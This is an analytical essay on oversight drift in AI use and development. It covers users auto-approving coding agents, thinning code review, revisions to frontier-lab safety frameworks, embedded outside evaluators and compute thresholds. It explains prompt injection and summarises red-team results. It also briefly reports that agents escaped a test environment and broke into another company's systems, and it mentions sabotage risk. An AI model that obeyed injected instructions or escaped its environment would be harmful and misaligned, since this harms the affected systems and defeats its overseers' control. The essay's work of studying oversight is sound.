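Few organizations publish how often their staff still check automated decisions, but AI developers release a lot of data on how people supervise agents. They also publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, which specify which model capabilities require which safeguards. Researchers can use these records to look for drift among both the people who use AI and the companies that build it.

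### How users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code at a time when the default setting still required them to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this share rose gradually with experience to more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. The gradual rise is consistent with people slowly coming to trust the agent, but some may just have got round to changing a setting they had never liked.

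Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people had changed how they supervised the agent and had not necessarily stopped supervising it. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which indicates that many people were following the work.

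The same figures are also consistent with a loss of oversight. If experienced users set longer tasks, each turn contains more actions, so interruptions per action may have fallen even though interruptions per turn rose. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

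Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Permission prompts had not been protecting people well. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

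This is good evidence that the classifier made most users safer, although the testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less about damaging it. But Anthropic had asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The prompts were meant to make someone think about each command, and by 2026 many people had evidently stopped doing that. The experiment did not measure how much an attentive reviewer would catch, and a new check can easily beat current practice while catching less than that.

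### Twice as much code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI raised the number by roughly 50%, with company-wide trends accounting for the rest of the increase.

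The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Human review changed much more:

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
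| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's pull requests roughly tripled, so people commented on more of them than before. But on these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Some of that increase was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

A steady rate of reversals is reassuring only about faults that people notice, and code can become harder to maintain without ever failing. He et al. therefore say they cannot rule out harm to quality. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output.

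Reviewers of open-source AI projects have also had to spread their attention more thinly, which can happen without anyone relaxing a rule. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared code review at 224 organizations in early 2024 with review up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code. Human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others, some of which probably also involved AI. Multiplying these figures suggests, very roughly, that reviewers wrote at least as many comments as before but had about three times as much code to cover.

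Some researchers at AI companies say they hardly read code any more. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that researchers were becoming less able and less willing to "take true ownership" of work that AI models drive. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026. In these cases Claude completed most of a task from a general request, and a person supervised and approved the result, which does not require understanding it in detail.

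### Accepting a known weakness

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were normalizing deviance. His argument applies especially to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and an agent reads and obeys them. Models could not reliably resist such attacks, but companies increasingly let agents act on untrusted material and relaxed human oversight because nothing had gone wrong the last time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his conclusion that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison wondered whether anyone would care until prompt injection did enough harm to make headlines.

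Rehberger's use of the phrase is closer to Vaughan's theory than many others, because companies knew about the fault and a run of luck made it easier to accept. Still, a company can knowingly accept a risk because the benefits are worth it. To show normalization, Rehberger would also need evidence that particular companies had lowered their own standards.

Developers kept working on the problem. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automated check. If repeats of the same scenario count as one trial, zero successes in 72 trials rules out only success rates above about 4% for Anthropic's models, by the 3/*n* rule, and real attackers can keep inventing new scenarios.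 By then, developers had also disclosed serious security incidents involving their own agents, which made it harder to argue that nothing had gone wrong.

### Parallels with earlier disasters

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, extend the argument from users to the companies that build frontier models. They compare these companies with the organizations behind Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and confusing instruments misled the operators, who had long handled small faults informally. The comparison rests on four mechanisms:

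| Mechanism | Earlier example | Proposed parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule left engineers having to prove that a flight was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes caution hard to argue for |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles returned safely with damaged seals | Models pass their tests and cause no disaster after release |
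| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, known problems did not reach people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's checking, including on MCAS | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The first and last rows are the most convincing, because anyone can see that AI companies compete fiercely and largely set their own rules. Evidence for structural secrecy comes mostly from former employees, and outsiders rarely learn how people inside a company passed a particular warning along.

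Barkett and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their argument. They chose cases that investigators had documented exhaustively after a disaster, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Engineers can measure how far an O-ring has eroded, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. They also acknowledge blurring the difference between companies and states. Finally, AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers constantly, which NASA and Boeing did to a lesser extent. They reply that awareness is not enough if the pressures remain, and NASA's record after Challenger supports this.

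The paper's most useful suggestion is a test for telling learning from normalization before a disaster. Researchers would collect every revision of the developers' safety frameworks and compare their dates with those of other events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become stronger or more precise. If they are normalizing deviance, the language should become more permissive after competitors' moves, and clauses about competitors should become more entrenched. The paper does not carry out this test.

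### What developers changed in their safety frameworks

A simple version of the test is to sort the changes by direction and by the developer's stated reason. Anthropic keeps a dated log of revisions to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Fortune (2025) describes the main changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| Date | Change | Direction | What the developer cited |
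|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between rounds of testing instead of three | Looser | Rushed tests are less reliable |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | Tighter | A need for clearer thresholds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one | Looser | Competitors' releases |
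| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from the framework | Looser | Its definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of malicious insider from the threats its stricter security standard covers | Looser | Nothing specific; it calls the revision minor |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Looser | Competitors' likely conduct |
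| February 2026 | Anthropic requires itself to publish risk reports and safety goals | Tighter | Transparency and accountability |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | A better fit with the threat |

Anthropic relaxed its testing deadline in October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late. The company itself disclosed the delay and some other shortfalls, and judged that they posed minimal risk. Relaxing a deadline just after missing it resembles what NASA did with the space shuttle's seals. But more careful tests could well be worth a longer wait, and the company did not justify the change by arguing that nothing bad had happened.

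The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the stricter, industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Even some of the company's own safety goals are public targets that it will grade itself on, rather than firm commitments.

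One of the thresholds also changed. In March 2025 Anthropic had set it at the point where a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company concluded that its newest model had not reached that point, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. In the July 2026 version, the threshold for automated research is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. A model could pass the old threshold and still fall far short of the new one. But a separate section, which can apply much earlier, calls for a strong argument that AI systems with extensive access will not carry out sabotage.

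Anthropic tightened other parts of its practice, apparently because of what it had learned. It began writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models because it had become less able to rule out dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's revision is harder to classify. According to Fortune, the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, it can release a model that reaches the High capability threshold once it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. These labels describe what a model can do, so a "High" model with safeguards in place is not necessarily more dangerous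 than a "medium" model under the old framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision included stronger requirements for reducing risks, and that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards.

The framework had a visible effect in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra, one day after reaching that conclusion. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and in December the UK AI Security Institute reported that its own tests supported OpenAI's Critical rating of the model for cybersecurity. In about three years, OpenAI went from ruling out any release above medium risk to releasing a model with its highest capability rating. Whether that change was drift or progress depends mostly on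 how well the safeguards work.

The case for dropping persuasion from the framework is weaker. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's argument that the risks did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and calls it unpersuasive. The old framework's Critical level had covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. That sounds severe enough to qualify, and redefining the category does not make such a model less dangerous.

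Google DeepMind (2025) revised its Frontier Safety Framework to define its critical capability levels more sharply and to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It said it wanted to reserve the most rigorous rules for the most serious threats. This could strengthen or narrow the framework, depending on which threats it leaves out. In April 2026 the company added a new kind of threshold, tracked capability levels, in some areas. These revisions support the normalization hypothesis less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's revisions do.

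### What the test can tell

The reasons companies gave for changing their policies partly support the idea that standards have drifted. OpenAI and Anthropic both referred to competitors when they made the clearest retreats from earlier promises, in April 2025 and February 2026 respectively. Several additions to the policies responded instead to new evidence or a need for accountability, which suggests that a company can improve one part of its policy through learning while weakening another because of competition.

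Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 differs from NASA's in the 1980s. NASA's managers believed that damaged seals were safe enough. Anthropic says the world might be less safe if it alone kept its old promise, and does not claim that the promise was stricter than safety required. The company is responding to production pressure, but it acknowledges this publicly and argues for its response, so critics can challenge the argument.

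Comparing dates will not settle the matter either, because competitors release new models often. If rivals make one major release a month on average, at random times, there is a 63% chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given revision, even if the two are unrelated. A better test is whether loosening follows rivals' releases more often than tightening does, but three companies have not yet made enough revisions for a reliable answer. Researchers would also need evidence from inside the companies, since the published reason for a revision may not be the real one.

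### Standards that depend on competitors

A policy has a moving baseline if it lets a developer relax its standards in response to what competitors do. Under the clause that Fortune describes, OpenAI could become willing to release a model it would otherwise hold back after a rival releases one. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all the others, and each could truthfully say that it had followed its own policy. Each company's release might then justify the next company's. Trading halts for single stocks have the same weakness, because the reference price falls with the market.

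Anthropic has also committed to following its stricter recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, so an agreement between developers, or a law that bound all of them, could raise the standard it holds itself to. Without one, Anthropic argues for the stricter recommendations but does not promise to follow them. It has also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is right, though this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

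Anthropic defends changing its promise as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the rest continued, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but made the change because it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for.

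This defence works better for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with an attack from one company's model, withholding a similar model may protect people very little. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds to the total risk even if a rival's model is just as dangerous. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, adding the second raises the total risk from 1% to 1.99%. The company also has to judge whether the rival's model is really similar, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that it is.

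Both companies have agreed to let independent assessors work inside them, which opens such judgments to some outside scrutiny. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate framework to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, is still the foundation of its approach.

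### Staff who resigned in 2026

Barkett and colleagues suggest using former staff's testimony to check what the policies leave out. Several people who left OpenAI in 2024, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, publicly criticized its approach to safety. Barkett and colleagues write that several accounts by former staff of AI companies describe standards eroding as release after release caused no visible harm, a pattern very close to what Vaughan found at NASA.

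People who resigned in 2026 made broader accusations. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports quotes him calling the company's culture "broken" and reports OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

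These are serious judgments by people who knew the companies well, but they do not identify a particular standard that changed or explain why it did. People who resign in protest are also not typical of their colleagues, many of whom may think the safeguards are adequate. If anything, open dissent suggests that normalization is incomplete, because some insiders still consider current practice unacceptable. At NASA, by contrast, nearly everyone who worked on the boosters had come to accept some damage to the seals.

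Resignations can also speed up a shift in the baseline, because they remove people who remember the earlier standard and might object to the next change. Anyone who joined Anthropic after February 2026 has worked there only under a policy that takes competitors into account.

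## Fixed reference points as a check on drifting standards

A fixed reference point is a standard that people set in advance and do not change when practice changes. It needs more than a number and a date to resist drift. An organization can keep to an earlier standard after everyone who remembers it has left, provided that somebody wrote it down and people have to act on it.

People have to set a fixed reference point before the pressure comes, because managers who choose a limit the week before a launch will probably choose one that permits the launch. Whoever measures against the reference point should not profit from the next step. New staff have to be able to find it, or they will take current practice as the standard. Crossing it also has to lead to a particular action. NASA had a written rule that critical seals needed a backup, but the agency could waive the rule when it wanted to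 fly.

### Fish counts and marine reserves

Old records can supply a starting point that nobody set at the time. In 2005 the fisheries scientist Andrew Rosenberg and colleagues used the logbooks of New England schooners to estimate that about 1.26 million tonnes of cod lived on the Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, in 1852. By the early 2000s there were less than 50,000 tonnes, about 4% of the 1852 estimate. That estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but even if it were three times too high, the stock would still have fallen by nearly 90%. The captains who kept the logbooks also had no stake in modern arguments about quotas.

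Where nobody recorded what a coast was like before fishing, people can close part of it to fishing and watch how it changes. In the 1970s New Zealand created a marine reserve near Leigh. Divers later found many more large snapper there than on fished reefs nearby, and kelp grew back on rock that sea urchins had stripped bare. Anyone who knew only the fished coast could have mistaken the bare rock for the coast's natural state. A reserve shows how an area recovers, but the result may not exactly match what was there before fishing, and fish that swim across the boundary make the comparison with fished areas less clear.

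For many species of groundfish off the US Pacific coast, managers set the permitted catch by comparing the spawning stock with an estimate of how large it would be without fishing. They reduce the catch once the stock falls below 40% of that unfished level, and the permitted catch reaches zero at 10%. A manager who has only ever seen the stock at 15% still has to follow a rule based on the unfished level. US share trading also halts automatically after a steep fall in prices, but the starting point for measuring the fall resets every day.

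### Keeping some decisions as they were

An insurer could create something like a marine reserve by having people decide a random 1% of its claims from the full files, without AI. If it handled a million claims a year, the reserve would contain 10,000. Suppose customers won appeals against 3% of the AI system's decisions and 2% of the reserve's. With that many claims, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance. The reserve would also keep a few people in practice at deciding claims. But comparing appeals would miss errors that nobody appealed against, and the comparison would be worthless if managers sent the reserve only easy claims.

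The insurer also needs to know whether it could take all the work back, which it can measure with drills. For one day each quarter, staff could try to decide every incoming claim without the system. If they got through 80% of the day's claims in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, taking the work back would be getting harder, however accurate the system was. The insurer could decide beforehand to hire and train more people if the figure fell below half.

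In 2015, about a decade after the Navy had stopped teaching navigation by the stars, the US Naval Academy began teaching it again, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The Academy could still find people who knew how to do it. An organization that never holds drills may not learn that its last experts have gone until it needs them.

Comparing current practice with the starting state, not just with last year, takes less effort than a drill, but somebody has to record the starting state. Anthropic has begun to publish figures that outsiders could use for this comparison. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Because the company already relied heavily on AI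 when the first figures were collected, outsiders can use them to measure later changes but not earlier ones. Later figures will be comparable only if the company keeps its definitions the same.

### Yes-or-no displays

How a slow change is presented affects whether people notice it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which some people saw a chart of a town's winter temperatures and others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The two sets of data were matched so that their underlying trends were equally strong.

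Across experiments with 799 participants, people who saw the lake chart rated climate change's effect on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher than people who saw the temperature chart. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would have a 61% chance of giving a higher rating than one from the temperature group. *Informing the Boiling Frog* also reports that the lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, and that the results held with real data from lakes.

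Further experiments suggested that yes-or-no data create the illusion of a sudden shift. This calls for caution, because the lake group saw a break that was not in the underlying trend. The participants were also rating a town's climate, which is different from deciding whether to approve a change at work. Still, a display that slightly exaggerates a slow change may help people who would otherwise overlook it.

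The insurer could report each year whether people had read the full file before every refusal, or whether staff had passed the latest drill. A change from "yes" to "no" would be hard to miss. But a yes-or-no answer hides any change that doesn't cross the threshold. If the question were whether people reviewed at least half of all decisions, the answer would be "yes" at both 100% and 53%. Managers could also set the threshold so low that they would never fall below it. Reporting the underlying figure alongside the answer would avoid the worst of these problems.

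### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, people can sometimes use a standard that does not relax at all. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in optimization. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. It held that someone moving along the edges could always get from one corner to any other in a fairly small number of steps, at most some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions. (A polynomial here is a formula that uses only fixed powers, such as squares or cubes.)

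The disproof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Lean applies the same rules to an AI system's thousandth proof as to its first, whereas a human referee who had found no mistakes in the first 999 might well start to skim. Lean's verdict also doesn't depend on how eager the company is to announce the result.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture. They also have to check what the proof assumes, because Lean lets users add their own assumptions. These checks take much less time than reading the whole proof, but people can become careless about them too.

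Outside mathematics, a software company may be able to prove that a program never writes outside a certain folder, which usefully limits the damage an AI agent can do. But nobody knows how to write a similar statement that is true exactly when an insurer has treated a customer fairly.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of AI models have to rely on tests instead. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for that ability, they can ask novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. The framework connects the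 result to a decision about developing or releasing the model.

A year without an attack does not change the result of such a test, so the test guards against false reassurance better than a record of harmless releases does. But the threshold is difficult to set. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which one more unit always means the same amount. A threshold for a particular task avoids part of this problem, though somebody still has to decide how much the novices must improve before it counts.

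When a result is close to a threshold, the developer has room to choose how to describe it. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 the company wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had exceeded 2 overall. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

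Anthropic's public statement was defensible because the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public could debate this only because an outsider had read the private version.

### What outside assessors can publish

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove confidential details.

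The first large test of this arrangement came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

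OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The actual terms are narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own terms in unusual detail, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's:

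| Assessor | Placement | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, six staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say that it did so and whether this affected its findings |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
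| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce accepts no payment for the work, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

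By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were already disputing the scope of the assessment. Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI treated the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outsiders cannot yet tell whose account is accurate, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo kept the right to describe the limits of its work.

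That right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can put less weight on the conclusion, but they still lack the evidence. Someone who wants to know in 2028 how much Anthropic's research has changed since October 2026 will need figures that the company redacted. METR could repeat its measurements only if Anthropic still gave it access.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) harshly criticises this dependence. Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Gyges goes too far in concluding that the arrangement is no meaningful check. By publishing its doubts about the factor of 2, METR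 gave the public information that Anthropic had not volunteered, though it could not have made the company act on those doubts.

### Deadlines under the White House accord

Dates are easier to check than capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force added some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

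By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor, which is a yes-or-no question.

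The deadlines are less demanding than they look. A company could meet all the December ones before an auditor had examined a single model, and no date requires the auditors to finish. The companies themselves write the standards due in January. The accord is nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no set penalty. For now, the accord mainly calls for certain people to be appointed and certain documents to be written. It could become a stronger reference point if the companies published their standards and the auditors reported whether the companies had met them.

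### A fixed number can go stale

A reference point can weaken even if nobody waives or rewrites it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Lawmakers chose computing power partly because it is easier to count than capability, and developers can estimate it before training starts. When Anthropic supported the law, it called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation.

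In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) add that the figure includes the later stages of training, and that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. The law therefore still has some force. But the threshold stayed fixed while developers learned to get more capability out of each operation, so models below it became more powerful.

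In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone would have left this incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most companies' because it believes it trains more efficiently. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk.

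Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Suppose that each year developers need a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and regulators would have the same problem again. If they kept lowering the threshold, it would eventually cover many small projects as well.

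Pretraining loss is another measure, with different faults. It measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on this measure. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a count of operations, this ties the limit to people's ability to oversee the model.

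But a model can improve greatly after pretraining while its pretraining loss stays the same. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic proposes combining tests of the finished model with measures of its ability to evade monitoring and of the share of AI development that AI does. Using several measures makes a limit harder to get around, but it also gives a company more results to dispute.

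### Who may change a reference point

Standards sometimes have to change. In a warmer sea, a species may never return to its former numbers, so a rule based on those numbers could keep a fishery closed needlessly. Scientists can use each year's conditions to recalculate how large the population would be without fishing, but if they blame the environment for a decline that fishing caused, the new baseline will hide that decline.

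The people who want to take the next step should not also decide whether the limit still applies. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers advance to each stage of a release only on positive evidence of safety, and that whoever can halt a release be independent of the people who ship it. The same separation makes sense for changes to the thresholds. A company could give the final decision on such changes to an independent board committee and publish any written objections from its safety staff with management's answers. Committee members would still depend on the company for information, so an outside assessor should be able to speak to them directly, as Transluce can at OpenAI.

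Legislators can also plan for revision. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update the Act's computing threshold and classify a model below it as posing systemic risk. Starting in 2027, a California state department has to recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature would have to make any change. Requiring a vote of the legislature makes the rule harder to loosen quietly, though the European procedure can respond faster.

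A revised limit should not normally apply to the case that prompted the revision. If a model has just crossed a threshold, its developer could apply the old rule to that model and the new one to the next. This removes much of the temptation to find fault with a limit just when it becomes inconvenient. It can also hold a model to a limit that really was mistaken, so the committee might allow exceptions if it had named in advance the kind of evidence that would justify them.

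People also need to compare results from before and after a standard changes. Suppose the insurer defines a serious error as one that costs a customer more than $500, then raises the amount to $1,000. Its reported rate of serious errors will fall even if the system has not improved. If the insurer reports the rate under both definitions for the next few years and keeps the old definition on file, new staff can see how much of the fall came from the revision.

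Making a rule easier to tighten than to loosen is sensible where a mistake could be irreversible, but extra caution can also do harm, as a rule against using AI would have done in the Swedish breast cancer trial. An emergency restriction could therefore take effect at once and come up for review after a set time, with somebody responsible for finding out whether it helped.

Waivers need an end date too. An unusual case may justify one, but NASA waived its launch constraint on the booster seals for six flights in a row. An organization could limit each waiver to a single case and require an independent review before granting a second for the same reason. After a second waiver, managers would have to fix the problem or openly propose a new standard.
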